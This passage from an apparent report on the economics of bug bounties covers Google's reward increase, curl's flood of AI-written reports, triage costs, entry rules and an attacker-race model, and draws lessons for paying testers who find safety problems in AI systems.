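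Wang and colleagues made these intervals by drawing new samples from their list of bugs 500 times and recalculating the elasticity each time. The intervals reflect how much the result depends on which bugs happened to arrive, but not whether something other than the reward brought them in, so the real uncertainty is wider. The average reward is also an unsteady measure. In the comparison programmes it rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although the published rewards had not changed.

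Google paid about $333,000 for the 20 top-tier bugs it received in six months. Under the old rewards, it would have paid about $15,000 for two. If the higher reward brought in all the other 18, each of those cost about $17,600 in additional rewards. That is only slightly more than the average payment of $16,600, because so few of the 20 would have been reported anyway. This estimate excludes the cost of triage and the higher payments for other bugs.

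Part of the change may come from how Google's reviewers labeled reports. Google introduced the bonus for exceptional reports along with the higher rewards, so reviewers may have marked more reports as exceptional because the label now earned a bonus. Google also regrouped its products in the July 2024 reward table, which could have affected how reviewers assigned tiers. Neither seems likely to explain a tenfold increase in top-tier bugs.

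Google's own engineers and automated tools might have found the same bugs a little later. Wang and colleagues could not compare the reports with the company's internal findings, and they call whether Google would have found the bugs anyway a major open question. The study can therefore show that a higher reward brought in more reports of a certain kind, but not how much harm those reports prevented.

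### Who responded to the money

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had taken part before the increase, from newcomers, who sent their first report afterwards. Veterans found fewer bugs in total than before, which is normal because some people leave in any six-month period and others run out of ideas. But they found more top-tier and high-merit bugs. Most likely, they had always been able to find such bugs, but the work had not paid well enough.

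The number of people joining each month did not noticeably rise. Most newcomers never find a real bug, and the number who found at least one in their first six months grew only a little. But newcomers found a larger share of the bugs than newcomers had in the preceding six months or in the same months of 2023. Most of that gain came from a few very productive people.

To explain this pattern, Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of researcher. Incidental researchers, who make up most of the participants, come across bugs while using Google's products for work or as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing up the bug worth the trouble, but paying them more than that has little effect. Professional researchers treat bug hunting as a major source of income, choose their targets partly by how much they pay, and can move between companies. The data contain no information about anyone's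 job, so this explanation is an interpretation of the results.

If this is right, a flat increase for everyone is a poor use of money. In an invented example, a programme pays $1,000 each for 90 easy reports from incidental researchers and 10 hard ones from professionals. Doubling all rewards brings in 20 more hard reports and no more easy ones. Total payments rise from $100,000 to $240,000, so each additional report costs $7,000. If the programme doubles the reward for hard reports only and gets the same 20 extra, payments rise to $150,000 and each additional report costs $2,500. To do that, it must be able to tell hard findings from easy ones and publish in advance which earn the higher reward, so that professionals know where to look.

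By the same reasoning, a programme that cuts its smallest rewards too far could lose incidental researchers, who notice problems that nobody thought to list. The study doesn't show how low is too low, because Google left its lowest rewards roughly where they were. Wang and colleagues also suggest another possible reason for the weak response at the bottom: researchers may already be finding most of the easy bugs. In that case, higher rewards for easy bugs wouldn't bring many more reports, whatever the researchers' motives.

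### Why bounty hunters can look indifferent to price

In an earlier study, *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) concluded that higher bounties bring few extra reports. They used more than 50,000 valid reports made between August 2014 and January 2020 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms. For the typical programme, they estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to the bounty was between 0.1 and 0.2. In their main results, doubling a programme's average bounty was associated with about half an additional valid report a month, when the median programme received four. They took this to mean that small companies could run a useful bounty without paying much.

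Sridhar and Ng say that they probably underestimated the elasticity because their data did not include the severity of each bug. A severe bug takes longer to find and earns more, so a month with a high average bounty may be a month with a few difficult reports, which partly hides the response to money. Sridhar and Ng used statistical substitutes, such as the number of recent data breaches, to separate cause from effect for some variables, but not for bounty size. Their elasticity therefore comes from comparing programmes and months that happened to pay different amounts, not from a deliberate change in price like Google's.

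The two studies largely agree on how the total number of reports responds to higher rewards. Google's overall elasticity of 0.21 is close to the HackerOne range. The studies seem to conflict only because Wang and colleagues could look at the best bugs separately. Top-tier bugs supplied nearly a quarter of Google's rise in reports, but they were only about 1% of the total before the reward increase, so even a large response among them barely changes the overall elasticity. The median bounty in the HackerOne data was only $367, so few reports in that sample were likely comparable to Google's top tier. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners, eager for exposure, care least about bounty size and that the best hunters care more, which fits the distinction between incidental and professional researchers.

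Competition between programmes is another part of the explanation. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most had a burst of discoveries in the weeks after launch and then a long decline. Each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with a drop of slightly more than one report at each existing programme.

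Maillart and colleagues use a model to explain why researchers move between programmes. A researcher's expected payoff is the chance of finding a certain number of bugs, *k*, multiplied by the total reward for finding them. Within one programme, the total reward grew roughly as *k*^1.40, because later bugs paid more, but the chance of finding that many fell as *k*^−1.85. The expected payoff therefore changes as *k*^−0.45, so aiming for twice as many bugs in the same programme lowers it by about 27%. Across all programmes together, the exponents were 1.24 and −1.05, so the expected payoff rises slightly with *k*. A researcher therefore does better by working on several programmes than by staying with one. The calculation leaves out the cost of her time, which they could not observe.

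This suggests spending money to attract people who haven't yet looked at a system. In the same data, twice as many researchers was associated with slightly more than twice as many bugs, while each researcher tended to find only a limited number. Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing attention to major updates and perhaps raising rewards for a short time around them, since new code gives experienced researchers a fresh chance to find bugs. A developer could do the same when it releases a new AI model.

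Sridhar and Ng found that new programmes had no statistically significant effect on the number of reports existing ones received. Their estimates were negative but very imprecise, so they are weak evidence that there is no effect. The abstract of *Hacking for Good*, an earlier Stanford version of the study, reported that new programmes do take reports from existing ones, so the result evidently depends on the analysis.

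Wang and colleagues knew of no major reward increase at Google's main competitors in 2024, so Google's offer stood out to researchers who choose programs by what they pay. The elasticity of 7.24 therefore applies to one company raising its rewards while its competitors don't. If several AI developers raised their top rewards together, each would probably gain less, and the only new work would come from people who would otherwise not have been looking for problems.

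### After AI tools spread

Wang and colleagues chose 2024 partly because it was a quiet period. They also report counts up to September 2025, by which time many researchers were using AI tools to find bugs and write reports. The total kept growing, as did the numbers of newcomers and successful newcomers. Top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year, possibly because researchers had already found the more accessible ones. The rise in newcomers could be a delayed effect of the higher rewards, or AI tools could have made it easier to start.

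The data cannot separate these causes. OpenAI, Apple and others also changed their programmes in 2025, and Google added AI products to its abuse programme, so that programme no longer works as a comparison. Google's later freeze on product vulnerabilities in its open-source software removed the other half of the comparison group. Now that automated reports are easy to produce, raising rewards may well attract more low-value submissions than it used to. If so, a general increase in rewards would be worse value for money now than in 2024.

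All these elasticities come from Google's and HackerOne's data on software vulnerabilities, so applying them to AI safety findings is extrapolation. The closest evidence comes from Google's AI products, which accounted for most of the additional high-merit bugs in the comparison programmes in 2025. This suggests that opening a new target to testers can bring in excellent reports without higher rewards for existing targets.

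## What does it cost to run a paid channel open to everyone?

Opening a target to everyone also brings in reports from people who have found nothing. Rewards are the most visible cost of such a channel but often not the largest. The table lists the other costs and who bears them.

| Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Triage | The sponsor's staff or volunteers, or a platform's reviewers |
| Duplicates | The reviewers who read them and the testers who earn nothing for them |
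| Disputes over validity or severity | The reviewers, the tester and sometimes an outside body |
| Platform fees | The sponsor, unless the platform waives them |
| Payment and legal checks | The sponsor or platform, and testers who must supply documents |
| Delayed repair of real problems | The product's users |
| Searches that find nothing | The testers |

Most software companies hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to run their bounties. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), these platforms take in reports, check them, settle disputes and process payments. The company still has to decide which bugs to fix and then fix them.

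### Curl's bounty

The best-documented example is curl, an open-source tool that other programs use to transfer data over the internet. Its founder and leader, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. He opened a bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg, reports that the bounty paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. In almost seven years it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

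Curl paid little of that cost itself. Donations funded the first rewards, and then the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that raises money from large companies, took over. HackerOne hosted the programme for free. Curl's security team of seven, most of whom work on curl part-time, still had to triage the reports. A charity that paid the rewards for an AI safety bounty would likewise leave the triage to the developer unless it also paid for reviewers.

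For the first few years the work was manageable. By January 2024 curl had received 415 reports, of which 64 (15%) were vulnerabilities and 77 were ordinary bugs. The other two-thirds were neither, but Stenberg could usually dismiss them quickly. That became harder when testers began to submit text written by AI models. In December 2023 he spent 19 minutes reading a piece of code three times to find a flaw described in a well-written report, then questioned the reporter until the afternoon before closing the case. A report in May 2025 included faked debugging output and named a function that curl does not contain.

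In 2025 the share of valid reports to curl fell below 5%. Stenberg classed about a fifth of that year's submissions as "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-written reports, but the other reports had also got worse. Curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026.

AI tools removed the effort that used to discourage weak reports. If writing a report takes $100 of a tester's time, a $500 reward makes the report worth sending only if it has at least a one-in-five chance of success. If she uses a model to write it and spends only $1 of her time, a one-in-500 chance is enough. Review time does not fall in the same way, because a well-written false report takes longer to disprove.

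### Hours per valid report

In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. He said 5% of reports in 2025 were valid, so the team handled twenty reports for every valid one.

| Effort per report | Hours per report | Hours per valid report at 5% | Hours per valid report at 15% |
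|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, 30 minutes each | 1.5 | 30 | 10 |
| Four people, one hour each | 4 | 80 | 27 |
| Four people, three hours each | 12 | 240 | 80 |

The bottom row is an extreme, since Stenberg said reports only sometimes took that long. But even the lowest estimate at 5%, 30 hours, costs more than the average reward if a reviewer's time is worth more than about $38 an hour. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl, so one difficult report could use up all of a volunteer's time for the project that week. Eight reports arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote.

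These are rough estimates by one person who was arguing for changes to the programme. But they leave out the strain of the work, which he thought was at least as serious as the hours.

### After the payments stopped

On 4 February Stenberg said that ending the bounty might not make much difference, but by the end of the month he reported that the flood of reports had largely stopped. When curl stopped paying, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so some people may not have known where to send reports. GitHub's system did not let reviewers publish rejected reports, label them or leave private notes for each other. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

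The reports changed from that day. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that they were coming in at about double the 2025 rate, that slop was no longer a problem, and that 15–16% were valid, the same share as before the decline. Almost all showed signs of AI use. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them.

AI tools improved in the same months as the reports did, so the better reports can't be credited to ending the bounty. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. It is also unclear whether money caused the flood of reports in 2025. Stenberg suspects it did, but HackerOne's figures showed that other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had received about as many reports as before, or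 slightly fewer. An audience member at Stenberg's talk described a 600% increase at a project that had never offered a bounty.

Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. This was nearly as many as in the whole life of the bounty, though curl paid rewards only for the first month of the year. Paying for such reports throughout 2026 would therefore have produced few additional ones. This may not be true for AI products, because anyone can read curl's source code, and several of its most productive reporters were companies that develop AI tools for finding flaws and gain publicity from success on famous software. Few companies have the same reason to test a competitor's chatbot for free.

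The main burden had moved from disproving false reports to dealing with true ones. For each vulnerability, the team has to write a fix, work out which versions are affected, publish an explanation and correspond with the reporter. Stenberg also points out that every published flaw makes security teams around the world check and update their own systems, which is work the curl team never sees.

The project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the team spent the time reviewing code that others had contributed, filling gaps in the documentation and taking holidays. He expected a flood of reports when the channel reopened, but in an email on 8 August Stenberg (2026) counted only seven in the first week, one of them valid. It is too early to say whether the closure harmed anyone. Flaws that testers would have reported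 in July stayed in the software longer, and attackers could have found them with the same tools.

By 5 September the queue was long again, and the team had stopped assessing reports for several days to finish a release. A queue delays good reports as well as bad ones. If reviewers can clear 100 reports a week and 120 arrive, after ten weeks a new report waits two weeks before anyone reads it. Oyama and colleagues report that Bugcrowd has cited a 334% rise in its queue volume over three weeks, which means the queue more than quadrupled.

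Reviewers can limit the harm from delays by dealing with the worst flaws first. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a serious flaw in curl, with everything the team needed to reproduce it. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The delays therefore fell mostly on lesser flaws. Since 26 October curl has handled those in public so that outsiders can help, although Stenberg concedes that each report still takes as much work and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit each flaw.

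### Duplicates

When more people search the same product, duplicates grow faster than discoveries. Suppose each tester has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular flaw. With ten testers, the sponsor can expect one report, and there is a 65% chance that at least one of them finds the flaw. With forty, it can expect four reports, and the chance of discovery is 99%. Quadrupling the testers raises the chance of discovery by about half, but it raises the expected number of duplicates nearly ninefold, from 0.35 to 3. If only the first reporter is paid, the share of correct reports that earn a reward falls from 65% to 25%.

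When many more people took up bug hunting during the COVID-19 pandemic, duplicates of valid reports rose disproportionately, which reduced the reward a tester could expect for good work, according to research by Zrahia, Gandal and others cited by Oyama and colleagues. AI tools probably make the problem worse, because testers who use similar models are likely to find the same flaws. That would fit the surge in duplicates at Google. Stenberg has noticed duplicates so detailed that he doubts people could have written them independently.

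Duplicate reports still take time to review, since someone has to establish that two differently worded reports describe the same flaw. But if five people report a flaw in a week, attackers will probably find it too, so the sponsor should repair it sooner.

### Disputes over what counts

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne had made public, of which reviewers had rejected 1,400. This proportion is a poor guide to how many reports are bad in general, because most rejected reports never become public. They classified the reasons for rejecting reports about information leaks. Some described bugs that were already known or that nobody could reproduce. Others were accurate but concerned another company's software, a product the rules didn't cover, harmless details such as a version number, or behaviour the vendor intended. Besides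 checking whether a report is true, a reviewer therefore has to know what the vendor has promised and which risks it accepts, and the tester may disagree about both.

Curl's longest dispute was about a bug that mattered only if someone connected to an address beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. The team fixed it on 8 December 2025 but did not class it as a vulnerability, and the reporter appealed to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the public catalogue of software flaws. MITRE asked the team to explain its decision in February, May and June, and the team gave much the same answer each time. MITRE ruled in curl's favour on 24 June, more than six months after the fix.

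Reviewers are not always consistent. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of similar reports that received different verdicts. In 60% of the pairs, the better verdict went to the tester with the higher reputation on HackerOne, and in 25% it went to the tester with the lower one. Favouritism may explain this pattern, but some of the reports went to different companies, which can reasonably judge the same weakness differently. In one pair, a company fixed the flaw, while the maintainers of another project rejected the same complaint because nothing sensitive was at risk on the affected page.

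### Why AI safety reports may take longer to check

AI developers do not seem to have published how long they spend on each safety report, so the comparison with software rests on argument rather than measurement. The first difference is that a model's behaviour varies between runs. A good software report includes a program that triggers the flaw, and the reviewer can often confirm it by running the program once. For an AI system, the reviewer may also have to estimate how often the attack works. Suppose the rules require a 50% success rate, as OpenAI's do for hijacked agents, and an attack really works 40% of the time. In ten tries, it has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and appearing to qualify. In a hundred tries, its chance of reaching 50% falls to about 3%.

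Testing a claimed jailbreak costs little, but judging the results may be expensive. To check a claimed universal jailbreak, a reviewer might ask the model ten harmful questions ten times each. If an expert needs ten minutes to decide whether each answer would help someone do harm, judging all 100 answers takes almost 17 hours, more than the highest estimate for a curl report. Experts who can judge an answer about biological weapons are also scarcer than programmers.

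Severity is also harder to agree on for a chatbot's answer than for a software flaw. Curl's team grades a flaw by comparing it with earlier ones and asking what an attacker could do. The harm from a chatbot's answer depends on what the user already knew, what else is available online and whether the answer is correct. Careful reviewers can disagree on each of these, and a tester whose reward depends on the grade has a reason to dispute it.

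Finally, a safety problem in an AI model may have no discrete fix. When the curl project fixes a software flaw, it can add an automatic test that shows whether the flaw has come back, and two reports resolved by the same fix are duplicates. If a developer trains a model to resist one jailbreak and a tester gets through with a reworded version, it is unclear whether she has found a new flaw or found the old one again. A programme that pays only the first reporter has to decide which it is before it pays anyone.

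Some AI reports should be cheaper to check than software reports, such as those showing a hijacked agent moving a file. A reviewer can also rerun a text prompt without special equipment. By contrast, curl's security team struggles to check flaws that affect only Windows because nobody on the team uses it. The extra cost of checking AI reports is therefore likely to fall mainly on reports about what a model says, which OpenAI and Google largely exclude from their open programmes.

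### Can AI do the triage?

Cheap triage by AI models may not be accurate enough to remove most of these costs. Zheng and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 only the text of each report. It correctly accepted 91% of the valid reports but caught only 28% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, which is worse than the 86% it would have scored by accepting everything.

It did much better when the researchers also gave it similar past reports and the reasons for any rejections. It then caught 86% of invalid reports and accepted 89% of valid ones. They tried this only on reports about information leaks, which made up 9% of the total.

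If five of every 100 reports are valid, as with curl's in 2025, a filter this good would pass on about 18 of them and cut the time spent per valid report from between 30 and 240 hours to between 6 and 49. It would also reject one valid report in nine, or about half a valid report per 100 submissions. At the $300 per submission assumed earlier, it would save about $24,600 per 100 reports, so it is worth using if a valid report is worth less than about $45,000. A programme looking for catastrophic flaws would need a person to check the rejected reports, which would use up much of the saving.

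Curl's experience in 2026 suggests that AI tools are better at finding real problems than at judging how serious they are. In May someone with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, used it to scan curl and sent the team a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one. In November an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities, which the team judged as follows.

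| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 were real problems, but the curl team considered only five to be vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity flaws, which explains some of the gap. These tools were also looking for flaws rather than sorting reports. A tool with access to curl's past decisions might grade more accurately, as GPT-5 did when it saw earlier rejections.

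Better grading would still leave curl with most of its current work. Earlier in 2026, about 15% of its reports were vulnerabilities and about 43% were ordinary bugs, so even a perfect filter could have discarded only about four in ten. AI tools can suggest fixes, but the team usually had to write its own, and eleven of the bugs from the November scan were still open when Stenberg wrote about it.

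AI may save a sponsor more if it finds flaws before outsiders do. Curl's developers made between 200 and 300 repairs in eight to ten months after scanning their own code with three AI tools. Once a sponsor has repaired a flaw, it has no reports or duplicates to triage and no reward to pay.

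## Can entry rules keep out worthless reports without losing good ones?

Sponsors can also discourage worthless reports before anyone sends them. In May 2025, when curl was flooded with AI-written reports, Stenberg wrote that the project would charge people for wasting its time if it could (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many sponsors and platforms now require something of testers, though more often extra work or a wait than a fee.

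A flat charge per report makes careless testers pay more for each valid report. If the charge is $20, a tester who is right half the time pays $40 per valid report, while one who is right once in a hundred reports pays $2,000. The charge may also drive away some careful testers.

### Demonstrations, deposits and caps

GitHub, which hosts software projects, explained in *Raising the bar* that its bounty program now requires a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. It considers a report incomplete if the tester only writes that a flaw "could lead to" harm. Testers may use AI tools but must check the output themselves. These rules deter people from submitting a tool's output without testing it.

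Some flaws are hard to demonstrate without causing harm. Oyama and colleagues cite a complaint from GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked passwords and keys. Reviewers had closed its reports of leaked private keys without payment because they wanted proof of exploitation. Getting that proof would have meant attacking someone's system. This is one company's account, and it doesn't show how often such reports are lost. But testers of AI systems face the same difficulty. To prove that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, a tester has to obtain that help. A developer could avoid this by accepting a demonstration on a harmless question that the same safeguard blocks.

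Cantina, a bounty platform, lets sponsors require a refundable deposit with each report. In its example of a $100 deposit, the tester gets the money back if the report is valid or merely out of scope, but Cantina keeps it if the report is low-effort or AI-generated. Without a deposit, a report that takes $1 of a tester's time and could earn $500 is worth submitting if it has at least a one-in-500 chance of success. If she lost a $10 deposit every time she failed, it would need about a one-in-46 chance, and with a $100 deposit, about one in six. A tester who is 90% sure of her finding would lose only $10 on average on a $100 deposit.

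Deposits have drawbacks for honest testers. Their money is tied up until the report is reviewed, and some lack a convenient way to pay. The platform also keeps the deposits for reports it judges "low-effort", a vaguer standard than "invalid". The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, avoids this conflict of interest by having testers destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency with each report, so nobody profits from a rejection. However, even testers with valid reports don't get their money back.

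Entry rules can cap how many reports one person sends. Immunefi, a bounty platform for blockchain software, accepts one report every 24 hours from a newcomer until they earn their first reward, according to Oyama and colleagues. This stops one person from sending fifty guesses in a day without hindering someone who has a single good finding. It does little when a thousand people each send one report. One person could also use many accounts, so Immunefi bans anyone who opens extra ones to get around the limit.

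Under Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit*, a new account can have only one report awaiting review at a time and can send at most six a week. This stops newcomers from filling the queue, but it also holds back good testers when reviews are slow. If each review takes two weeks, a good newcomer can send only about two reports a month. Intigriti, a European platform, starts newcomers with a limit of two open reports, according to its *Submission limits (open submissions)*. The limit rises with the share of a tester's last 20 reports that were valid, and disappears at 80%.

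### Track records, withheld payments and bans

Code4rena runs contests in which testers look for flaws in blockchain programs. Its *Signal metrics* defines a tester's signal as the number of her valid high- and medium-risk findings divided by the number she has submitted. The signal determines how many reports she can send to each contest.

| Signal | Maximum reports per contest | With verified identity and tax details |
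|---|---|---|
| None yet, or below 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 to 0.39 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.4 or more | 10 | No limit |

Code4rena calculates a signal only after three high- or medium-risk submissions to finished contests, so a newcomer limited to one report per contest needs at least three contests to get a signal. Testers in the top 50 on certain rival platforms can ask to skip this stage. Code4rena's *Submission guidelines* require a working demonstration for the more serious findings in most contests on Ethereum-style code, but make it optional for testers whose record gives them a signal of 0.4 or higher.

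Node.js, an open-source system for running JavaScript programs, shut newcomers out more completely. Its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) says the security team received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than it could handle. The team began to require a minimum score on HackerOne's own version of signal. Newcomers without a score could still send a few reports at first, but from 19 February they had to message the team privately on Slack, a chat service.

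HackerOne normally gives researchers who fall below a programme's threshold three trial reports. According to HackerOne's *Restricted from submissions*, the three are shared across all such programmes, and some programmes do not accept them. A researcher who uses all three must wait 90 days for more unless one of her reports succeeds, according to HackerOne's *Signal requirements*. A programme that refuses trial reports benefits from the records testers build elsewhere, but if every programme refused them, no newcomer could build a record.

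Unfair verdicts also make a score unfair. If reviewers favour known names, as the results of Zheng and colleagues suggest they may, a newcomer whose report is unfairly rejected loses her reward and can also send fewer reports afterwards. Scores raise a further problem for AI safety, because a biologist who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous advice may have no record in software security.

Sherlock, which ran contests like Code4rena's, let newcomers submit findings right away. Under its *Meeting the Payout Criteria*, it withheld a tester's rewards until she had submitted two valid findings and at least 20% of her submissions were valid, then paid her everything it owed. The first condition stopped people from opening many accounts and sending one guess from each, and the second stopped them from sending unlimited guesses from one account. These conditions replaced a fine for invalid findings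 and are gentler on regular testers, but someone who finds one serious flaw and never finds another gets nothing. Sherlock has since replaced the contests with a different service.

Platforms can ban people who don't respond to these measures. In March 2026 Bugcrowd announced permanent bans for "submission farming", or sending large numbers of low-effort reports. A banned tester can return only through an appeal that includes an identity check. Ten invalid reports in a row lead to a review and possibly a 30-day suspension.

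Bugcrowd traced some of the worst accounts to security companies that seemed to be training AI systems. The companies sent weak reports from many accounts and used the reviewers' verdicts to teach their systems what a valid finding looks like. Sherlock's payment rule would not deter them, because they want the verdict rather than the reward. Identity checks make it harder for them to return under new names. In May 2026 Bugcrowd began requiring these checks for its managed bounties, but kept its unpaid reporting programmes open to unverified accounts so newcomers could still gain experience.

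### The race against attackers

All these rules make it harder to report flaws but not to exploit them. Oyama and colleagues modeled when this leaves a vendor worse off. Their model extends a 2024 one by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw first earns the bounty and some reputation. If an attacker finds it first, the vendor suffers a breach and then repairs the flaw.

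A researcher's expected payoff from searching is

*π* = *K* × *P* × (*p* + *g*) − ½*wα*²

Here *K* is the chance that a severe flaw remains in the released product, *P* is her chance of being the first to find it, *p* is the bounty and *g* is the value of the reputation she gains. Her effort is *α*, and *w* sets how costly it is. Her chance of being first falls as more researchers join, so her payoff falls too.

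An entry rule adds a cost of taking part, *f*. This stands for the time spent on a demonstration, the risk to a deposit or any similar burden. Researchers join until the last one to enter only just breaks even, which economists call a free-entry condition:

*π*(*n*\*) = *f*

where *n*\* is the number who take part. If a platform raises *f*, some researchers leave, and the rest have a better chance of being first. People stop leaving when the payoff has risen to match the new cost.

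The vendor's expected cost has three parts:

*C* = *K* × (*A* × *D* + *R* × *p*) + *β* × *n* × *α*

The first part is breach damage, where *A* is the chance that attackers reach the flaw first and *D* is the damage from one breach. The second is the bounty bill, where *R* is the chance that a researcher reaches the flaw first. The third is triage, which Oyama and colleagues assume grows with the researchers' total search effort, *n* × *α*. The triage burden, *β*, combines the work per report with the number of reports per unit of effort.

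They then chose example values, including ten attackers and breach damage of 30, and raised the cost of taking part from 0.1285 to 0.1750. The table gives their results, plus figures calculated from them.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expert researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort per researcher | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total search effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Each researcher's chance of being first | 1.7% | 2.3% |
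| Chance that any researcher is first | 44% | 20% |
| Chance that any attacker is first | 58% | 81% |
| Expected breach damage | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Expected bounty bill | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Total cost before triage | 13.1 | 14.3 |

(The chances add up to slightly more than 100% because of a simplification in the 2024 model.)

Before counting triage, the rule leaves the vendor worse off by about 1.18, because the extra breach damage exceeds the saving on bounties. Total search effort falls by 5.57, which saves 5.57 × *β* in triage. The rule therefore helps the vendor overall only if *β* is above about 0.211. These figures are in the model's own units, so a vendor cannot convert 0.211 into hours or dollars per report.

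Each remaining researcher does better after the rule because she has fewer rivals and searches harder. Her chance of being first rises by about a third, but the researchers as a group become less than half as likely to win the race. A platform that monitors the success rate or average earnings of its active researchers would therefore see those figures improve while its customers became less safe.

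The loss is greatest for vendors with the most to lose, because breach damage grows with the stakes while the triage saving does not.

| Damage from one breach | Cost added by the rule if triage is free | Break-even triage burden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.118 |
| 30 | 1.18 | 0.211 |
| 100 | 11.01 | 0.849 |
| 200 | 32.65 | 1.916 |

In the last two rows, the rule drives out every researcher. Above the break-even point, the vendor gains only because its triage bill was so large that it would have been better off with no bounty. An AI developer worried about catastrophic misuse of its model is in the same position as these high-stakes vendors.

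So far the vendor has kept its bounty fixed. If it can reset the bounty when the rules change, it never gains from a stricter rule in the base case. A vendor that wants fewer reports can get them by lowering its bounty, which also saves money. A stricter rule instead raises researchers' cost of taking part, so the vendor must pay more to attract any given number of them. With *β* at 0.20, the vendor does best by raising the bounty from 17.3 to 19.7. It then keeps 42% of its researchers, when the old bounty would have kept none, but its total cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

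This argument assumes that a vendor can use its bounty to control how many reports it gets. Oyama and colleagues concede that the recent surge came from the spread of AI tools, not from any change in bounties. Curl stopped paying and still got more reports in 2026 than the year before.

### How far to trust the model

Oyama and colleagues invented the parameters, so the break-even value of 0.211 should not guide decisions. They varied the parameters thirteen times and found a break-even point every time, but it ranged from 0.118 to 1.916.

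The model's most serious omission is worthless reports. All its reports come from experts' search effort and cost the same to process, so an entry rule can reduce triage only by driving away experts. Real rules aim to drive away people who find nothing. When 95% of reports are invalid, as at curl in 2025, the benefit of doing so could be much larger than anything in the table. The model therefore shows how much is lost when a rule deters good researchers, but not whether the rule is worth having.

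The example values also make attackers unusually strong. An attacker gains about three times a researcher's total reward, so attackers win most races, but studies have found that attackers exploit only a few percent of disclosed software flaws. When Oyama and colleagues reduced the attackers' gain until attackers won between 5% and 50% of races, the break-even point fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. A vendor with a triage burden of 0.20 would lose from the rule under the original values but would at least break even with the lower gains.

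Attackers and researchers may rarely find the same flaws. The research organisation RAND found that less than 1% of the flaws it studied were also found by someone else within 90 days, though about 40% were over fourteen years. If the overlap is small, losing a researcher rarely helps an attacker.

The race between testers and attackers could matter less for AI jailbreaks than for software flaws, because there are often many ways past the same safeguard, and a tester who reports one may not stop an attacker who uses another. It could also matter more, because in the model the vendor notices the first attack and repairs the flaw. Someone who quietly gets weapons advice from a chatbot may never be noticed, and the flaw would then stay open.

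A sponsor can partly check its own rule without the model. The rule has certainly helped if it saves more on triage and bounties than the damage from one breach multiplied by the fall in valid severe reports. Suppose a rule saves $120,000 a year and the sponsor gets three fewer valid severe reports. The rule helped if a breach costs less than $40,000. If a breach costs more, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might never have found those three flaws. Waiting to see whether breaches increase takes much longer. Oyama and colleagues calculate that the fall in reports in their example would be detectable after about 13 events, but the rise in breaches only after at least 112.

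### Paying testers to check their own reports

Oyama and colleagues conclude that a filter that removes only worthless reports, and seldom rejects a good one, is better than a barrier for everyone. A sponsor can get some of the same benefit by giving testers an incentive to do the filtering. In 2016, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags modeled the incentives for validating reports on bounty platforms, including the cost of processing reports but not a race with attackers.

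An invented example shows why testers may not check their work. A tester has a possible flaw with a 20% chance of being real, and the reward for a real one is $500. If she reports it unchecked, which takes $1 of her time, she gains $99 on average. If she first spends $50 of her time checking it and reports it only if it is real, she gains about $50 on average. She earns more by not checking, although four out of five such reports will waste the sponsor's time.

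The sponsor could add $250 to the reward for any valid report that comes with a record of the checks. Checking would then earn her $100 on average, slightly more than sending the report unchecked. For each real report, the sponsor would spend an extra $250 but avoid reviewing four false ones, which saves $1,200 if triage costs $300 a report. A deposit of more than about $61, lost whenever a report is false, would also make checking the better choice, but it would leave her worse off, and she might go elsewhere.

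The bonus works only if the sponsor can tell real checks from invented ones. AI tools can write a convincing record of tests that nobody ran, as the faked debugging output sent to curl showed. A sponsor could re-run a random sample of the checks, or pay the bonus only after several valid reports in a row.

### Planting flaws to keep people searching

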